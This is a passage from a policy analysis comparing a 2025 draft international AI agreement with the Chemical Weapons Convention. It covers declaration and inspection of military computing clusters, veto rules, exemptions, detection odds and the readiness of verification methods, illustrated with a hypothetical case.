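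Vetoes could also deadlock decisions about access. The draft's governing body, called the Executive Council like the OPCW's, would start with two members, the United States and China, each able to veto the technical body's decisions. China could reject light monitoring of an American intelligence site as too weak, and the United States could reject anything stricter. If the technical body then ordered the site's chips turned off, the United States could veto that too. The draft has no rule for breaking this deadlock. Norvia has no veto, so it would depend on the two powers to treat its signals building as sensitive.

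### Challenge inspections by consensus

Article X lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, including an undeclared or military one, if there is credible information about dangerous AI activity. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the AI council's call for an inspection, compared with up to about five days under the CWC. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it, although OPCW inspectors may not search people under the CWC. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the AI council changes the limit.

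The short deadline applies only after the AI council has agreed to the inspection by consensus. The draft does not exclude an accused member from that decision, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own bases or an ally's. If Velland suspected Norvia of hiding a cluster at Karsk and China opposed an inspection, the request would fail. Under the CWC, China alone could not stop the inspection.

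The host and the requesting state must also both approve the inspectors. The technical body would help members maintain lists of inspectors approved in advance, which should prevent some disputes. The article requires inspectors to protect the host's secrets and report only what is relevant to the agreement. Unlike the CWC's rules on managed access, it does not set out what a host may cover or lock during the visit.

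Under the draft, a state would find it easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. Article XII allows a single member with credible evidence to take military action that is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions. The AI council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the council can veto any finding against itself. A state whose request for an inspection had failed could therefore claim that force was its only remaining option.

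Scher and colleagues would supplement inspections by protecting insiders who report secret military projects. They note that governments may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. Article X covers public officials and contractors, forbids states to prosecute them for reporting violations in good faith, and offers them asylum. A technician at Karsk who told a foreign government about an undeclared cluster would have this protection, even if Norvian law treated the disclosure as espionage. Defence ministries may find this as hard to accept as the inspections.

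### What the draft takes from the chemical treaty

Each article comes with notes on earlier treaties, including the CWC. Scher and colleagues cite these treaties to show that similar measures have been politically possible, but they caution that a precedent does not prove a measure will work for AI.

| Provision of the AI draft | What the notes cite | Traced to the CWC? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring and inspecting clusters (Article V) | Chemical weapons production facilities, nuclear arms treaties, a 1922 naval treaty | Partly |
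| Lighter access for sensitive sites (Article VII) | No specific precedent | No |
| Challenge inspections (Article X) | The CWC's challenge inspections | Yes |
| Answering questions from other members within 5 days (Article XI) | The CWC's 10-day limit, which the draft shortens | Yes |
| The Executive Council (Article III) | The governing board of the nuclear safeguards system | No |
| Withdrawal with 12 months' notice (Article XV) | The CWC, with 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty, with a year | Partly |

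The closest precedent in the notes for declaring military sites is the 1991 START I nuclear arms treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement. The notes also cover the CWC's production facilities, but not that treaty's rule on who owns a site.

For monitoring, the notes cite missile treaties, the cameras that international nuclear inspectors use, and the American officials stationed in power plants and slaughterhouses. None of these is a precedent for giving armed forces lighter treatment. The notes do not mention the CWC's managed access, which would have been an obvious one.

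They describe the draft's challenge inspections as modelled on the CWC's, although the draft's voting rule is almost the reverse. They also cite the 1998 US law that implements the CWC as an example of a government making private industry comply, but do not mention that section 307 lets the President refuse an inspection on security grounds.

### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Six include challenge inspections and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to move chips into monitored facilities. The comparison has no category for military sites. It also leaves aside legal and sovereignty questions, the grounds on which a defence ministry would probably object.

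| Proposal | How others would learn about a cluster | Challenge inspections? | Military clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The state declares it | Yes, if the AI council agrees | Included, with lighter access possible |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chipmakers and owners report each chip | Yes | No separate rule in the tracking scheme |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Operators report large uses, and states look for hidden ones | Yes | Included by implication |
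| Harack and colleagues | A registry of chip locations | Yes | Not a category in the comparison |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Declaration when a state joins, then detection | Compared, not proposed | Not mentioned separately |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers report their production and sales to a global registry and give each powerful chip a unique identifier. A second database would record who owns each chip, where it is and what it is for. Auditors would visit large data centres, sometimes without warning. The tracking rules contain no exemption for armed forces, and an army's purchases would appear in the sellers' records even if its government declared nothing. The proposal suggests the OPCW as one possible model for the body that would oversee chipmaking equipment.

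They also propose licences that limit how much computation a chip may do before its owner has to ask for more. These licences would work on chips with no internet connection, such as those in many secret military systems. If an international body issued the licences, it could stop a military cluster by refusing to renew one. An army could tolerate a few days of inspection, but it would be reluctant to depend on foreigners for permission to keep its computers running in a war.

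*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only uses of computing that involve thousands of chips running for several months. Many military clusters would be too small to be covered, including the 200 chips at Karsk. For larger clusters, the paper's goal is to verify that "no actor" has hidden data centres that it could use for violations, and that wording includes armed forces. The rules it considers verifying also include limits on military AI.

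The study proposes checking chips in a way that protects secrets. Devices attached to the chips, or security features inside them, would confirm what the chips had done without revealing the models, data or code. If this worked, military sites might not need a separate rule, because every site would have the same protection. But states could probably get around these devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying could be used sooner, but an armed force can restrict at least the first two.

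In Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) has one of the fuller sets of checks, including resident inspectors, approval before training, satellite surveillance and whistleblower protection. The tables are not evidence for or against a military exemption, because they do not show whether any of these checks would apply differently to an army.

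The size threshold also affects which military clusters are covered. *A Narrow Path* would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ FLOPS (roughly 100 H100-equivalents), and *Keep the Future Human* would do so from 10¹⁸ FLOPS (roughly 1,000). A military cluster of 50 H100-equivalents would fall below both thresholds but would have to appear in the register that Scher and colleagues propose. A higher threshold could considerably reduce armed forces' exposure to oversight without formally exempting them.

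### Would anyone notice an omission?

A government could leave a military cluster off its register, whatever an agreement requires. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. That is more than 600 times the 2025 draft's threshold for declaration. The cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if a government concealed it.

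Military sites have other advantages for a state that wants to hide a computing cluster. Aircraft and drones can capture more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Monitoring electricity use requires the power company's help, and a government could probably block that help at its own bases.

Sales records are more promising because almost all advanced chips come from a few manufacturers. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. However, sales records do not show where a chip is now, and a military could obtain chips through a company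 that appears to be an ordinary customer.

### Existing rules that leave defence out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor carries out the work. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still comply. The Act's nearest equivalent to a declaration of computing clusters is its requirement that companies notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It does not require anyone to declare the clusters themselves.

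The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no register of computing clusters.

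The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 contains the closest existing scheme to a declaration of clusters. Article 12 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report annually on matters including their size, energy use and water use. The threshold is roughly 500 H100-equivalent chips, at about one kilowatt each. The article exempts data centres that are used for defence or civil protection, or that provide services only for those purposes. A commercial data centre with a few military customers would still have to report.

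These exemptions exist partly because the organisations that made the rules have limited powers. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work. The rules also have different aims from an arms treaty. Omitting an air base makes Europe's energy statistics slightly less complete, but no government relies on those statistics to know whether a rival is secretly training a powerful model. Still, a defence ministry that wanted an exemption from an AI treaty could copy the wording of any of these three exemptions.

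### Talks between the United States and China

The 2025 draft depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which Scher and colleagues sketch how to reach in three stages. In the first, the two governments would issue joint statements, research verification and make limited declarations about chips. In the second, they would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres. In the third, they would negotiate on monitoring and consolidating clusters. Scher and colleagues do not specify in this sketch whether the early exchanges would include military data centres.

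In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI after a summit between their presidents. Axios and Reuters reported that the American announcement included a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and that the next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue, as announced, commits either country to declare its computing clusters. It is unclear whether the subject has come up in the talks since.

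## Does the chemical weapons precedent fit AI computing?

The chemical weapons precedent fits the duty to declare AI clusters fairly well, but it is less useful for checking them. Inspectors can count the chips in a military cluster much as they count shells in a depot. However, the state then destroys the shells but keeps using the chips, and a count does not show what the chips are computing.

### Sites that stay in use

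The CWC's list of depots becomes less useful to an enemy as the depots are emptied. Under the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the list of clusters would stay useful to an enemy for as long as the agreement lasted, and the clusters could still be used to break the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled all AI chips and the industry that makes them. Their draft would keep the chips running because existing AI is useful, and they accept that a violator could then move much faster.

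A military laboratory that makes sarin to test gas masks is a closer parallel to state AI computing than a chemical weapons depot is, because the laboratory may operate for as long as the army wants it. The state declares the laboratory's production every year, keeps it within fixed quantities, and admits inspectors and monitoring instruments. Armed forces have therefore already accepted permanent checks on a working military site.

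The CWC limits the size of the reaction vessels at a state's main small-scale facility, and the AI draft would similarly let its technical body limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Chips with slow connections could still run finished models but would be of little use for training.

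The two cases differ most in scale. The CWC allows each country a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals. The AI draft doesn't limit how many chips an army may own, although its council could limit yearly chip production. Copying the laboratory rule exactly would mean capping military computing, and defence ministries would probably resist a cap even more than a requirement to declare their computing.

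### Purpose and capacity

Under the CWC, whether a toxic chemical is a weapon depends on what its owner intends, whereas the AI draft covers any cluster above a certain size, even a weather service's supercomputer. One could argue that this difference makes the CWC no precedent for the AI draft, but both texts consider capacity and purpose. The CWC relies on capacity where intentions are hard to inspect, as in its one-tonne threshold for production facilities. The AI draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says.

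A capacity rule also leaves less to argue about than a rule based on purpose. A government can describe an undeclared nerve agent as defensive research, but if a rule applies to 16 or more chips, it cannot plausibly argue that 200 chips are exempt.

But capacity thresholds go out of date much faster for computing. A tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1993, while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds every year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three to offer the same protection. Monitoring would eventually have to reach consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

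The draft tries to keep its thresholds from going out of date by banning research into more efficient training. It also lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. The CWC needed no ban on chemical research to keep its definition current, because its general purpose criterion covers agents that nobody has invented yet.

### How much armies would give up

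Many armies had come to doubt the value of chemical weapons by the time they gave them up, but they value computing and want more of it. This difference affects both their willingness to sign an agreement and how much an inspector might learn.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates military technologies on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast an owner can convert it between them. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need closer inspections to detect cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, and each inspection reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

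| | Few military uses | Many military uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Inspections risk secrets, but states can often rely on their own intelligence, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections and can usually tolerate them, as with nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone" where agreements nearly always fail, as with anti-satellite weapons |

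In a study of 24 technologies, Vaynman and Volpe class chemical weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian chemistry but confined to specialised units with narrow tasks. An inspector looking for mustard shells therefore learns little about the rest of an army. The chemical industry had more to lose from inspections because its products are used throughout the economy, and companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets.

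They place AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look the same from outside, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. Armed forces will also build AI into so many other systems that they will refuse it. The Reagan administration raised a similar objection to inspecting satellites in 1984, when it told Congress that the resulting disclosures could "create an unacceptable risk".

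Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion about AI is a prediction, because their data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. They acknowledge that no agreement limits the technologies they excluded, but they attribute this partly to states having little to gain from restraint.

The AI draft also avoids the difficulty of telling military models from civilian ones, because it bans large training runs for everyone. Inspectors need to establish only how much computation went into a model, which is still hard but is a narrower question than what the model is for.

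A technology can also move out of the dead zone or away from its edge. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s partly because both countries launched civilian and military rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s military missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space launchers, and the two governments could agree on limits without inspections. The AI draft is meant to create a similar separation by discouraging owners from keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. An inspector could then visit the AI building without seeing the rest of a base. Armies might be able to do this with large clusters but not with AI in command posts or aircraft, much of which would probably fall below the size threshold.

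The draft would also leave armies with computing. They could keep running existing models and would lose mainly the ability to train large new ones. States have given up useful weapons before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles that both found versatile and fairly cheap. That treaty is a better precedent than the CWC for giving up something an army values, but it is a worse one for permanent monitoring because its highly intrusive inspections lasted only for a set period.

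Being inspected can also have benefits. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow they were not building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack. A government whose rivals feared its AI programme might reason the same way.

Technology is only part of the explanation, and Vaynman and Volpe deliberately set politics aside. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control between rivals possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

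For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use a capability rather than whether they possess it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for poison gas by banning its use, which other states could observe. But under such a ban, states can respond only after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for many military uses of AI, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a system that could kill everyone.

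### Secrets and invisible work

A chemical inspector can swab the inside of a reaction vessel and may find traces of an agent even after a clean-up. A chip has no comparable residue from a banned training run once the run is over and the owner has deleted the files.

Chemical sampling also has limits, since it can identify chlorine but not what its owner meant to do with it. Computing clusters draw power, produce heat and exchange data while they run, and instruments can measure all three. Scher and colleagues think such measurements from outside a building would provide some clues but not enough assurance. Inspectors would need to see more, which makes secrecy the main obstacle.

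Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this obstacle explains most failures to limit weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. The first state will keep its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is what the deal saves both sides by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of building it. The factor δ, which is below 1, reduces the value of later outcomes. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Better monitoring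 raises τ, which makes honesty more attractive.

This sets a minimum level of openness. The model also has a maximum, above which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

For chemical weapons, there was some room between the least that inspectors must see to deter cheating and the most that a state will let them see. An army needs many tonnes of agent to affect a war, so secret arming is slow, and the gain from it is often doubtful. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating without seeing everything, and managed access kept them from seeing more than states would accept. For AI, a government may believe that one secret model would give it a decisive lead, and it could train that model quickly. For both reasons, inspectors would need to see more.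 States may also let them see less, because the same building may hold intercepted messages or war plans.

The model also implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A method of checking chips without revealing what they compute would therefore help an agreement more than any improvement in trust. But the model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs nothing, and neither is likely at a data centre.

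In Iraq, the two limits did not meet. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, according to the American-led survey that Coe and Vaynman cite, but it obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. A government that kept monitors out of an intelligence agency's data centre could also be innocent, and its rivals would have the same trouble believing that.

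The danger also depends on where inspectors go. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material, which is done at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, a smaller activity that could be hidden at many military bases. Inspecting the plants exposes far less than inspecting the bases. Computing has a similar bottleneck, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Counting chips as they leave its factories would reveal little about any army, far less than monitoring its computing could.

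### What an exemption would cost

Suppose an AI agreement copied the exclusion in the US nuclear safeguards protocol, and a state used it to keep a military cluster of 10,000 H100 chips off the register. The draft's assumptions are enough to calculate how long that cluster would take to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the ban begins.

- An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second in the standard 16-bit format, and about 1,978 trillion in the less precise 8-bit format that the draft assumes.
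- At 50 per cent utilisation, it does about 989 trillion useful operations a second, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴.
- The whole cluster does 10,000 times as many, or 9.89 × 10¹⁸.
- The run therefore takes 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The same method gives the times for other sizes. The prices assume about $31,000 a chip, from the draft's figure of $500,000 for 16.

| H100 chips | Approximate price | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) |
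|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 200 | $6 million | 14 hours | 59 days |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues call 50 per cent utilisation realistic but optimistic, and a large cluster might achieve less. At 25 per cent, the run would take only 56 hours. In a year at 50 per cent, the exempt cluster could do about 310 such runs, or a single run about 310 times the size the draft allows. By the draft's figures, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster could match in six days.

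A smaller exemption would not help much. To keep a banned run from finishing in less than a year, the agreement could exempt no more than 32 chips, which would be of little use to an intelligence agency. Several exempt clusters could also share one job and finish it sooner. The CWC can safely exempt a laboratory that makes under 100 grams of agent because that amount poses no military threat, and the draft's 16-chip threshold already exempts small computing clusters on the same grounds.

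A state might instead declare the cluster and refuse only the monitoring, much as section 307 lets the American president refuse chemical inspections. Rivals would then know the cluster's location and size, and they could watch its power supply. But an unmonitored cluster could complete a new violation every other day, while the contents of an uninspected chemical depot change little from month to month. For computing, exempting a site from monitoring therefore does almost as much damage as exempting it from declaration.

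### Who can stop an inspection

No state has used the CWC's challenge inspections, even though stopping one takes 31 of the OPCW council's 41 votes and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The AI draft's consensus rule would let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. The accused power would also see the evidence against it before deciding, and having to disclose evidence seems to be one reason the United States has not requested inspections under the CWC.

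The CWC's three-quarters rule would work very differently in the AI council, which would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Three-quarters of two is one and a half, so stopping an inspection would take both votes. If China accused the United States, neither could vote and the inspection would go ahead. If Velland accused Norvia, both powers would have to vote against the inspection to stop it. With five members, stopping an inspection would take four votes, whereas the draft's rule would let any one member block it.

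The case for the veto is serious. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both powers, so its rules have to reflect their position. They also expect each power to run its own verification effort. The United States backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1991, which suggests it would want some such protection. But a president who refused an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would break the treaty, and other members could respond. A veto would make the same refusal lawful, so rivals would learn nothing from it and have no violation to punish.

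The CWC's record also shows that a voting rule favouring inspections is not enough to get governments to request them. Governments held back mostly because they feared exposing their sources or giving a suspect a clean result. An AI agreement that relied on accusations would face both problems, even without a veto, so its most important checks would have to start automatically.

### Quotas and continuous monitoring

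One remedy is a quota that lets each state have a number of sites inspected every year without giving a reason or accusing anyone. A state could then act on secret intelligence without revealing it, and a clean result would embarrass nobody. The AI draft sets only a ceiling, of 20 challenge inspections a year. The 1991 START I nuclear arms treaty included quotas of this kind, and its parties carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, mostly at declared bases. A quota that covered undeclared sites would be more useful but would also give spies more opportunities.

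Inspection quotas are better for finding objects than for catching brief activities. Suppose a state declares 100 clusters, and inspectors visit 20 of them a year for one day each at random times. One cluster does a single banned run of 28 hours. The inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of visiting that cluster during the year. Their visit would overlap with the run only if it started within a window of about 52 hours, which is 0.6 per cent of the year. The chance of catching the run in progress is about 0.12 per cent, or one in 800.

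Continuous monitoring avoids this problem, which is why the draft relies on it for declared clusters. It needs no accusation or vote, and a violator cannot wait for the inspectors to leave. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Armed forces may find the INF Treaty's version easier to accept. For up to 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile plants and weigh or scan large vehicles as they left, but they could not go inside.

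The equivalent at a data centre would be meters on the power supply and outside connections. These might show that a cluster was idle, or much busier than its owner claimed, but probably not which of two demanding jobs it was doing. Continuous monitoring also covers only the clusters a government has declared, and Assad's government hid munitions while inspectors were working in Syria. A quota that included undeclared sites would help to address this.

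### Managed access in a data centre

Negotiators could adapt the CWC's managed access rules to computing. Suppose inspectors visit the signals building at Karsk, the Norvian air base, where 200 chips transcribe intercepted calls. Norvia's staff could hide unrelated secrets, much as they could during a chemical inspection. The inspectors would still need to count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and check how the machines are connected. If there were too many servers to open them all, the inspectors could choose which ones to examine.

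None of this would show what the chips had been doing. To learn that, the inspectors would need a record that Norvia could not alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how such a check might work. The owner declares each job and keeps the code and data. A small "trusted cluster" that both sides helped secure reruns selected parts of the work and compares the results. Power readings show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done. Ideally, the inspectors would learn only whether the work was allowed, just as a chemical inspector may have to use equipment that checks only for scheduled chemicals.

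Records would let inspectors check past use as well as present use. If a declared cluster of 10,000 chips spent 28 of a month's 720 hours on a banned run, inspectors who repeated the work of 50 randomly chosen hours would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of the 28. These odds are far better than those for a random visit, but they depend on the record being genuine, and a skilled cheat would try to disguise the banned work.

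Norvia might object to the method even if it worked. Its intercepts would have to enter a machine that foreigners had helped to build, and a hidden flaw could leak them. Norvia could reduce the risk by keeping the machine inside the signals building and destroying its memory after each check. The inspectors would then have to be sure that Norvia had not tampered with the machine between visits.

### How ready are the checks?

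As of 2026, the checks that best protect privacy are the least ready for use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper that had not been peer reviewed, identified six possible layers of verification. Each could in theory verify compliance alone, and using several together would compensate for the weaknesses of each.

| Layer | What it would do | Main obstacle in 2025 |
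|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Record what each chip runs | Unsolved security problems; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Proving that the chips did only that work; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Account for all the computing a cluster does | Detecting code designed to fool the check; building trusted clusters |
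| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Find contradictions between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and false declarations | Other states cannot easily verify the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology, but they are weakest at a military site, where staff hold security clearances and face prison for talking. The technical layers depend less on staff being willing to talk, but each government would need to trust the equipment. China would have reason to distrust security features in an American chip, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to want a Chinese sensor in a secret building. The paper proposes devices that both sides inspect beforehand, which would take time to design and test.

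Earlier research estimated that secure chip monitoring would take two to five years, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then. If the estimate is counted from their paper, the technology would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Fitting it to existing chips could take another one or two years. Less secure versions might be available within months, but a defence ministry could probably defeat them.

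The estimates also cover only the detection of training, which is easier than detecting whether an existing model is doing forbidden work, such as research towards a more powerful one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing such research much. Models have improved considerably since then, so monitors may have to watch how armies use AI as well as how they train it.

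Governments could start testing these methods before they agree on a treaty. The chemical negotiators agreed on national trials of inspection more than four years before the CWC opened for signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes and for hired attackers to try to defeat the equipment. An ordinary commercial data centre would be the easiest place to start, but a trial there would give little evidence of whether an intelligence agency could accept the same devices. To find that out, a government would have to let a friendly country's inspectors test the devices on one of its own secret clusters.
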